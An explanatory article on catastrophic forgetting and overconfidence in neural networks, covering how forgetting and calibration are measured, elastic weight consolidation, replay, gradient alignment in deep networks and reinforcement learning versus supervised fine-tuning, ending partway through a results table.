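# Catastrophic forgetting and overconfidence in neural networks

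## What forgetting and overconfidence are, and how they are measured

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks read medical scans, help steer cars and, in the form of large language models, answer questions in chatbots. Two failures recur in them. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on new data. A network is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, for example when it assigns 95% confidence to a set of answers but only 80% of them are right.

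### How a network learns

A network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A small network has thousands of them and a large language model has billions. Training sets the weights with the help of a loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are wrong and low when they are right. Calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the training program moves every weight a small step the other way. Then it takes the next batch of examples and does the same again:

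$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss on the current batch and $\eta$ for the step size. Nothing in the rule refers to examples outside the batch, so if a step improves performance on the current examples but worsens it on earlier ones, $L$ reflects only the improvement.

Ordinary training avoids this by shuffling the data. When each batch is a random sample of all the data, a step that lowers the loss on the batch tends to lower it across the whole dataset. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that gradient descent's guarantees hold only for the data it is currently training on. One of their experiments isolates the effect of order. They collected the successful answers that language models produced during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)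 on logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. Then they trained the original models on those answers, once in the order in which they had appeared and once shuffled. Shuffling reduced forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. The largest difference came from a Llama model with 3 billion weights on programming, where the average drop from each problem's best past score was 12.4 percentage points in the ordered run and 4.3 in the shuffled run. However, the ordered runs reached higher best scores in all six cases and also finished ahead in two of them.

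Shuffling requires all the data at once, so it is not possible in continual learning, which means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sets without full access to the earlier data. Training steps that improve performance on the new task then tend to push the weights away from the values that suited the old one. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), some researchers in the 1980s hoped that these many small changes would mostly cancel out, but experiments from 1989 onwards showed drastic forgetting. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples alternate, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Companies often respond by retraining the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, which is expensive.

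### Three settings for continual learning

How much a network appears to forget depends heavily on what it must do when tested. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning, the model always knows which task it faces. In domain-incremental learning, the task stays the same but the conditions change, as when someone learns to drive in sunshine and then in snow. In class-incremental learning, new classes arrive in stages and the model must choose among all classes seen so far. A network that learned cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must also tell a cat from a cow, although no stage of its training included both.

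The three researchers ran one test in all three settings. They split a standard collection of handwritten digits into five pairs of digits and trained a small network on one pair after another, without using any method to prevent forgetting. For comparison, they trained the same network on all ten digits together for the same number of steps.

| Setting | What the network must decide | Accuracy, pairs in sequence | Accuracy, all digits together |
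|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of two digits, with the pair named | 84% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | First or second digit of its pair, with the pair not named | 60% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of all ten digits | 20% | 98.2% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first two rows, so 60% is only slightly better than chance. A score of 20% is what a network would get if it recognised only the last pair it had studied. When the pair is named, one can train a separate small network for each pair, which rules out forgetting and reached 99.6%. A claim that a method prevents forgetting therefore means little unless one knows the setting.

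### Measuring what a network has lost

The standard measure of forgetting is best past accuracy minus present accuracy. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, wrote it as

$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

where $a_{l,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training up to task $l$. Suppose accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after the first round of training, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three. Forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure starts from the score right after the task's own training and gives 0.2, which misses the fact that the second task had helped with the first. *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a 2026 paper, reports the loss as a share of that starting score: by *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) the same history comes out at 0.29. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the formula is the same.

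A network that never changes forgets nothing, so low forgetting is not enough to show that a network learns well. Chaudhry's group therefore paired their forgetting measure with intransigence, which measures how far a network's accuracy on a new task falls below that of a reference model trained on all the data. Average accuracy cannot replace these two measures, because a network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network with the scores reversed.

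The "best past score" is also biased upward, because test scores are noisy and the highest of several tends to exceed the true level. A steady skill can therefore seem to have declined. Shen and colleagues correct for this by using half of the sampled answers to pick the best moment and the other half to score it. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raises a different objection, that a drop in accuracy may reflect confusion between similar classes. A network that learns to recognize wolves after dogs will mislabel some dogs as wolves, even if it has lost nothing it knew about dogs. This objection is strongest in the class-incremental setting, where the number of possible mistakes grows at every stage.

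For language models, an average over a whole test can hide losses, because forgetting one US president and learning another leaves the score where it was. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead count the individual questions that a model got right before further training and wrong after it. On multiple-choice tests some of those changes are only luck. Two rounds of coin-flipping on yes-or-no questions would make a quarter of the answers look forgotten. With $k$ options per question, the authors subtract the share they expect from chance,

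$$\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after. For the coin-flipper this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the corrected forgetting is zero. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, which is a simplification. Real models can often rule out one or two.

### Where a confidence number comes from

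A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, ends by giving each class a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes that probability as the network's confidence. Doubling all three logits leaves the answer as cat but raises the confidence to 98%. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidence, divides the logits by one fitted number. The probabilities over the network's classes add up to 100% whatever the input, so this classifier would divide the full 100% among cat, dog and fox even if the input were a lorry.

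A language model applies softmax to its whole vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes its initial training as lowering the average of $-\log P(\text{next token})$ over a vast body of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole answer, usually adjusted for length. A language model can also state its confidence ("I am 80% sure"), hedge, or refuse to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that these signals are not interchangeable. One may be reliable in a model where another is not, and chatbot users normally see only the text, not the token probabilities.

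### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated model, of all the answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this for every possible value of $p$ with a finite test. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size:

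$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A model might give 100 answers, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 65%. Of the first 60, 48 are right, so accuracy is 80% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. Of the other 40, 26 are right, so accuracy is 65% and the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

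The ECE depends on how one draws the groups, and it is easy to game. If the model attached 74% to all 100 answers, its overall accuracy, the ECE would drop to zero and the confidence would no longer help anyone to pick out the doubtful answers. The Brier score is harder to fool. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

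with $y_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in expectation it is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. A further measure, AUROC, looks only at ranking: it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For the same 100 answers, three ways of assigning confidence compare as follows.

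| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 65% | 0.09 | 0.2005 | 0.59 |
| 80% and 65% | 0 | 0.1870 | 0.59 |
| 74% on everything | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.50 |

Lowering the stated confidence from 95% to 80% fixes the calibration without changing the ranking, so a model can rank its answers well and still be badly overconfident. Good ranking is enough for sending the least certain tenth of cases to a human, but a doctor deciding whether to act on a 95% also needs good calibration.

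It is unsettled which of a language model's confidence signals is best calibrated. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared three signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by hedging phrases and then stated numbers. They also asked native speakers how sure various hedges sounded. People answered with ranges, which in English were about 23 percentage points wide on average, so converting "probably" to a single number leaves out that range. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities on a multiple-choice knowledge test in African languages, but about the same ECE for both in English.

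*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives a reason to distrust any simple ranking of stated confidence and token probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Across five models and four sets of questions, identical answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. This change moved the ECE gap between the two measures by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the typical gap of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it reversed which measure looked better.

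Poor calibration may also be fairly easy to correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 across four models, and a correction fitted on separate questions cut this to between 0.005 and 0.032. The stated confidence was miscalibrated but still carried usable information. Developers seldom publish the figures that would let outsiders apply such a correction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

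### Kinds of input and kinds of doubt

A calibration figure holds only for inputs like those used to measure it. Inputs may be familiar, resembling the training data; shifted, posing the same task under changed conditions; or wholly new, belonging to no class the network has learned. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats change of conditions and change of class as separate axes and illustrates them with driving. At night, the objects on the road are the usual ones, but performance may well drop. A bicycle is an example of a new class if the system never learned that category.

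The technical term for an input unlike the training data is "out-of-distribution", but researchers disagree about which inputs it covers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) includes shifted inputs, where the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes but the relation of labels to inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting new inputs, counts shifted inputs as familiar because a classifier should handle them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lets the definition depend on the application and notes that most work looks for new classes. A detector that flags every night-time photograph is therefore correct under the first paper's definition but raises false alarms under *COOkeD*'s. The two kinds of input also call for different responses, because a shifted input still has a correct answer among the known classes, while any confident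 classification of an input from a new class is an error.

Uncertainty has two sources that call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and further training won't settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when a digit classifier is given a Greek letter, and more data could reduce it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when uncertainty is aleatoric, and looking things up or training further when it is epistemic. Softmax probabilities do little to distinguish the two, since an even split between 1 and 7 could come from either. Standard calibration measures also combine them.

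### Why the two failures belong together

A model that keeps learning can lose a skill while its confidence gives little sign of the loss. *MT-CC* (Yun, Choi and Han, 2026) trained an image classifier on 100 classes in ten stages, replaying a small store of old examples. The gap between confidence and accuracy generally widened during training, and at the end it was larger for the older classes than for the newest. Anyone using confidence to detect forgetting would have missed much of it. Freezing a model, which means ending its training, prevents this kind of loss, but a frozen model still receives inputs it wasn't trained on and may answer those with high confidence too. For both updated and frozen models, it therefore matters whether confidence drops when the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

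Researchers have proposed two main explanations each for forgetting and overconfidence. Some attribute forgetting to old and new skills sharing the same weights, so that training on new skills overwrites old ones. Others attribute it more to how a model is trained than to the fact that it is learning something new. Some researchers also trace overconfidence to training, which can keep rewarding higher confidence after the answers are already right. Others trace it to the mathematical form of the network, which can produce high confidence on inputs far from any training example.

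## The view that new training overwrites shared weights

The oldest explanation of catastrophic forgetting is that a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. A weight that helps to recognise cats usually helps with dogs and foxes too, so changing it for one task alters the answers on the others. Designers can't simply remove this sharing, because it also lets a network generalise and cope with degraded inputs.

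### The first experiments

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network addition in stages. The network first learned 17 sums containing a 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9), then trained only on 17 sums containing a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within the first five rounds of new training, to 1% after another five, and to zero by the fifteenth. The early rounds disrupted even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

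The loss was surprisingly fast, particularly compared with human forgetting. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and at the stage where people still got about half of the first list right, the network got almost none. Changing the step size, adding units and freezing some of the weights did not solve the problem.

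Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in a different kind of network. These networks learned to reproduce each input as their output, and a close match between the two counted as recognising the item. Ratcliff presented items in sequence, as in a standard human memory test, and then tested retention. A single round of training on something new caused a significant loss. The networks retained items studied in groups better than items studied singly, though still badly, and adding units did not help. As the networks learned more, they also often became worse at telling studied items from new ones. French relates Sharkey and Sharkey's 1995 explanation that a network that has learned to copy enough patterns ends up copying any input, so every input counts as recognised.

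### Overlapping representations

French traced forgetting to overlap between internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in a network's middle layers. If two inputs activate many of the same units, correcting the network's answer to one changes weights that it also uses to answer the other.

French tested the idea by reducing the overlap between representations. His method, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activity of the most active units for each input and lowers that of the rest, so that each input depends on only a few units. It reduced forgetting considerably, provided there weren't too many patterns to learn. ALCOVE, a network from the same period, allows finer control of the overlap because each of its middle units responds only to inputs within a distance that the designer sets. Increasing that distance makes the representations overlap more, and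 interference rises. These results are better evidence than the original demonstrations because they come from changing the supposed cause and observing the effect.

If each input has its own unit, representations don't overlap and nothing interferes with anything else, but what the network learns about one input no longer helps with similar ones. French reviews several studies in which sparse representations, with few active units per input, led to poorer generalisation. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity problem, in which a system must respond to new information without letting it disrupt the old.

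Overlap does no harm when both tasks need similar values for the shared weights. French cites a 1993 study by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared when networks were first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain. New examples in such a domain resemble the old ones, so they need similar weights. The hardest case is a new input that closely resembles an old one but needs a very different answer.

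Brains may deal with the problem by dividing the work between two regions. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus learns new events quickly and then teaches them gradually to the neocortex. French also describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them rapidly. Networks show a similar effect of order, although relearning speed is an indirect sign of what an animal has retained.

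### How a step on one task damages another

Gradients make the idea of interference exact. Let $L_A$ be the loss on an old task A and $L_B$ the loss on a new task B. If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta w$, the loss on A becomes approximately

$$L_A(w+\Delta w) \approx L_A(w) + \nabla L_A \cdot \Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} H\, \Delta w$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply A's loss curves in each direction. A training step on B has the form $\Delta w = -\eta \nabla L_B$, with $\eta$ the step size. Substituting this into the second term gives the change in A's loss:

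$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} H\, \Delta w$$

The dot product $\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case a small step that improves B also improves A. When it is negative, the step makes A worse.

If training on A has reached a minimum, A's gradient is zero and the first term vanishes, so the change in A's loss depends on the curvature term. This term is never negative, because at a minimum the loss curves upward or stays flat in every direction. A small step on B can therefore only raise A's loss or leave it unchanged.

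A network with two weights can show how new training overwrites shared weights. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, its loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at zero. Task A is to give 1 for the input (1, 1). The two weights receive the same gradient, so they rise together and stop at (0.5, 0.5). Task B is to give 0 for the input (1, 0), where the network currently gives 0.5. B's gradient starts at (0.5, 0). Because the second input is zero, training changes only $w_1$, and the weights end at (0, 0.5). The network now solves B, but its output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

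For task A every entry of $H$ is 1, so the formula's curvature term is $\frac{1}{2}(\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2)^2$. With $\Delta w = (-0.5, 0)$ this is 0.125, which equals the entire rise in A's loss. The dot product matters once the weights leave A's optimum. At (0.4, 0.5), for instance, A's gradient is (−0.1, −0.1) and B's is (0.4, 0). Their dot product is −0.04, so the next step on B raises A's loss further.

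Yet the network has room for both tasks, since the weights (0, 1) solve both. Getting there from (0.5, 0.5) means lowering $w_1$ and raising $w_2$ by the same amount, which keeps $\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2$ at zero and leaves the error on A unchanged. Training on B alone missed this solution because B's data produce no gradient that would raise $w_2$.

### Elastic weight consolidation

If forgetting comes from changing weights that an old task needs, one remedy is to make those weights harder to change. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for this called elastic weight consolidation. During new training, it pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that matter most to the old task.

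The method follows from treating training as a search for the most probable weights $\theta$ given the data. If the data for tasks A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B, and the last does not depend on the weights. Everything that A's data imply about the weights is in the middle term, so in principle one can discard the data and keep that distribution. For a real network nobody can compute it exactly. Kirkpatrick's group replaced it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on $a_i$, the value that weight $i$ had after training on A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so training on B now minimises

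$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Bigl[F_1(\theta_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(\theta_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\Bigr] + L_B(\theta)$$

The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum, it equals the second derivative of A's loss with respect to weight $i$, but calculating it requires only first derivatives. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

The main test used handwritten digits. For each task, the researchers chose a different way to scramble the pixels and applied it to every image, so each task was as hard as the original but needed a different solution. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task soon after starting the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned new tasks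 while keeping high accuracy on the old ones, and errors grew only modestly over a long sequence of tasks. Earlier attempts using dropout, which switches off random units during training, had handled at most two scrambled tasks.

This was a test of domain-incremental learning only, not of the harder class-incremental setting.

In a second, harder test, an agent learned ten Atari games, returning to each several times in random order. Each game was worth up to one point, awarded for playing at human level, so the maximum total was ten. With ordinary training, the total stayed below one because the agent never played more than one game well at a time. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned several games, but it still scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. The agent also had other help, including a short-term replay memory and a few parameters reserved for each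 game.

To find the cause of the shortfall, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high $F_i$ did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the scores were at least partly tracking importance. But noise confined to weights rated as irrelevant did as much damage as noise that mostly spared the important ones, when it should have done none, so the method had rated some weights as unimportant when they weren't.

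In the two-weight example the method fails for a related reason. Both weights have an importance of 1, because A's loss curves equally when either moves alone. With $\lambda = 1$, training on B minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 0.5)^2$$

and stops at (0.25, 0.5). A's output is then 0.75 where it should be 1, and B's is 0.25 where it should be 0. A stiffer spring only shifts the error from A to B: at $\lambda = 9$ the outputs are 0.95 and 0.45, and the two errors add up to 0.5 for every value of $\lambda$. The single-weight importances leave out the fact that a rise in $w_2$ can make up for a fall in $w_1$. That information is in the off-diagonal entries of the matrix, and a penalty using the full matrix would lead straight to (0, 1). But the full matrix has as many entries as the number of weights squared, a trillion for a network with a million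 weights.

Later work supports elastic weight consolidation as a partial remedy. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title as the original study, repeated the scrambled-digit test and added one with rotated digits. Networks trained with the method again forgot much less than networks trained the ordinary way, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a 2026 review, reports that penalties of this kind need careful tuning and break down as tasks become less alike. This breakdown fits the mechanism, since a very different task is more likely to need large changes in weights that the penalty restrains.

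### Replay and separate weights

Replay addresses the cause of forgetting by putting the old task back into the loss. In the example, training on A and B together has a single minimum, at (0, 1), and gradient descent finds it. Replay doesn't require working out which weights matter, because the old examples produce a corrective gradient whenever A's output starts to drift. French reports that researchers tried many ways of choosing which old items to mix in, and all of them reduced forgetting. If the old data are no longer available, a network can generate substitutes for them.

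The drawback of replay is that it needs old data. Kirkpatrick's group considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because, in their setting, the stored memories would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Hospitals and phone companies may also have no right to keep old records, and replaying old examples takes computing time that could go to new ones.

The third classical remedy gives each task its own parameters. Training on a new task then cannot cause forgetting, because it cannot change anything that earlier tasks use. One version freezes the trained network and adds a small module for each new task. Chen and colleagues also describe SupSup, which keeps all of a network's weights fixed and selects a different subset of connections for each task.

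In the two-weight case, task A keeps the weights (0.5, 0.5) and task B gets a copy that trains to (0, 0.5). This solves both tasks, provided that the system has a way to select the right copy. But neither copy combines what was learned from both tasks. Any single set of weights that solves both tasks must give 1 for the input (2, 1), because that input is the sum of the two tasks' inputs. The shared solution (0, 1) does so, but A's copy gives 1.5 and B's gives 0.5.

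The table sets the results side by side. The costs draw on comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Kirkpatrick and colleagues.

| Method | Final weights | A's output (target 1) | B's output (target 0) | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on B alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | Forgetting |
| Elastic weight consolidation, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | Two extra numbers stored per weight; less freedom to learn |
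| Replay of A | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Stored data, privacy, longer training |
| Separate weights | (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | A growing model; the task must be known; less transfer between tasks |

### Why the damage is so large in deep networks

Shared weights explain why a network forgets some of an old task, but they explain less clearly why the forgetting is catastrophic. The weights of a large network can move in millions of directions, most of which barely affect the old task, so a change made for reasons unrelated to that task should be mostly harmless.

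French suspected in 1999 that the loss surface has cliffs, where a tiny change in the weights ruins what the network has learned. The evidence was indirect, because Kolen and Pollack had shown only that tiny changes in a very small network's starting weights could greatly alter how long it took to learn, not that they could make it lose an old skill.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on ten classes, computed how sharply the loss on those classes curved in each direction, and then began training on ten new classes. Nearly 10% of the update, by squared length, fell within the 0.06% of directions where the loss on the old classes curved most. A random update would have put about 0.06% there.

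They summarised the effect in a single number, $\alpha$, which compares the harm done by the actual update with the harm done by a random one of the same length. Near the old optimum,

$$\Delta L_A \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\;\alpha\;\|\Delta w\|^2\;\bar{h}$$

where $\|\Delta w\|$ is the length of the update and $\bar{h}$ the average curvature over all directions. An $\alpha$ of 1 means no worse than random. The measured values were around 1,000, and random updates of equal length caused almost no forgetting. Peng's group call this "adversarial" alignment, by analogy with attacks that seek out a model's weak points, though nothing in ordinary training is looking for them.

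The alignment persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, which suggests that similar data was not the cause. It also grew with the number of layers in networks trained on identical data. Peng and colleagues concluded that the old weights themselves must be influencing the direction of the new updates.

One explanation is based on how gradients travel through layers. A layer's gradient depends on the signals that reach it through earlier layers and the errors passed back through later ones. Training on the old task, with the usual mild penalty on large weights, leaves each layer passing a few directions strongly and shrinking the rest. The new task's gradients are therefore concentrated in those few directions. The old task's loss is most sensitive to changes in the same directions, because its own signals pass through the same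 layers.

For simplified networks without non-linear steps, they proved an approximate lower bound on $\alpha$ at the first training step:

$$\alpha \gtrsim \frac{n}{2d \cdot \operatorname{erank}\!\left(\Sigma^{\,2(1-1/L)}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights, $d$ the number of inputs and $L$ the number of layers. $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of the links between inputs and answers in the old task, and erank, the effective rank, is roughly the number of these links that are strong enough to matter. With one layer, the exponent is zero, so every direction counts equally and the bound is only 1/2. With two layers, the bound becomes $d/\operatorname{erank}(\Sigma)$, which is at least 78 for digit images with 784 pixels and ten classes.

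The two-weight example has one layer, and its $\alpha$ is exactly 1. It shows how interference arises, but interference can be worse in a deep network.

A further experiment tested whether removing the alignment removes the forgetting. Gradient projection methods remove the part of each new update that would change a layer's response to old inputs. In the two-weight example, this changes B's gradient from (0.5, 0) to (0.25, −0.25), and training then follows the harmless route to (0, 1). In deep networks, these methods reduce $\alpha$ from about 1,000 to about 100. Peng's group reasoned that the remaining alignment came from the errors passed backward, and added a second projection to remove it. For one projection method, tested on a sequence of twenty image tasks, this addition reduced the average accuracy loss on earlier tasks from 10.7 to 0.9 percentage points and raised final accuracy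 from 82.9% to 90.3%. The networks learned each new task slightly less well, reaching 91.2% accuracy instead of 93.1%. The size of the updates and the average curvature did not fall, so the improvement seems to come from the change in the updates' direction.

The result strengthens the case for overwriting, but the proof is narrower than the experiments. It assumes linear networks and new data made by randomly rotating the old, and it describes only the first training step. Curvature also explains only part of the later forgetting, which rose above the second-order estimate as training continued.

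### Data, similarity and order

How much a network forgets also depends on the tasks. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) studied online continual learning, in which a model sees each example only once. They derived upper limits on forgetting for convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The limits depend on the amount of data per task, the distance between the tasks' best weights, and the order of the tasks.

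More data can increase forgetting, because the model takes more steps away from the old solution and accumulates more noise. But for strongly convex losses, where the curvature never falls below a fixed positive value, training longer on each task also shrinks the part of the limit that comes from differences between tasks. Cao and colleagues trained small neural networks on six scrambled-digit tasks. With 1,500 examples per task, accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points after the later training. With 5,000, it fell by an average of 15.6 points, and final average accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 72.5% for the networks trained on 1,500.

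The theory measures forgetting by how far the weights end up from an old task's best weights. This gives the wrong ranking in the two-weight example, where the joint solution (0, 1) preserves A perfectly but is further from A's original weights than the damaging (0, 0.5). Distance is more reliable when a task has only one best setting of the weights, as it does under strong convexity, but large networks usually have many.

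Similarity has a more complicated effect than the upper limits on forgetting suggest. The limits never fall as the gap between tasks grows, and in the experiments less similar tasks did cause more forgetting. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity, which an upper limit of this kind cannot capture. The two-weight example has such a peak when the correct weights are (0, 1) and only the new task's input changes. An input of (2, 2) points the same way as A's, and the network already answers it correctly, so the weights don't change. An input of (1, −1) is perpendicular to A's, so learning it doesn't change A's output. Task B's input, (1, 0), lies halfway between these two directions and causes more forgetting than an input in any other direction.

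The limits favour spacing similar tasks apart if training on each task pulls the weights strongly towards that task's optimum, and keeping them together otherwise. In the experiments, keeping them together worked better. On six sets of image classes, accuracy on earlier tasks rose by 2.0 points when two similar tasks were adjacent and fell by 0.5 when they were at opposite ends of the sequence. This only weakly supports the theory, which could have accommodated either result, but it shows that the order of tasks can affect how much a network forgets.

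## The view that forgetting depends on how a model is trained

A model can learn the same new skill through two different training methods but keep much more of its old knowledge with one than with the other. Shared weights alone can't explain the difference, because old and new skills share weights in both cases. Some researchers conclude that the right data and training objective can largely prevent forgetting, and that it is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks. Most of their evidence is recent and comes from language models, which already have broad skills before developers fine-tune them (train them further on a narrower set of data).

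### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers that people or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two. They trained a Qwen 2.5 language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, in separate runs. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in simulation. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

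A gentler training run forgets less but also learns less, so a single run of each method would prove little. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with substantial forgetting. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a steep loss elsewhere. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same trade-off after supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

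In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Their supervised runs trained on answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points for their two largest models. "Loss" is the average drop on tasks outside the training, so a negative loss is an improvement. In the arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

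| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
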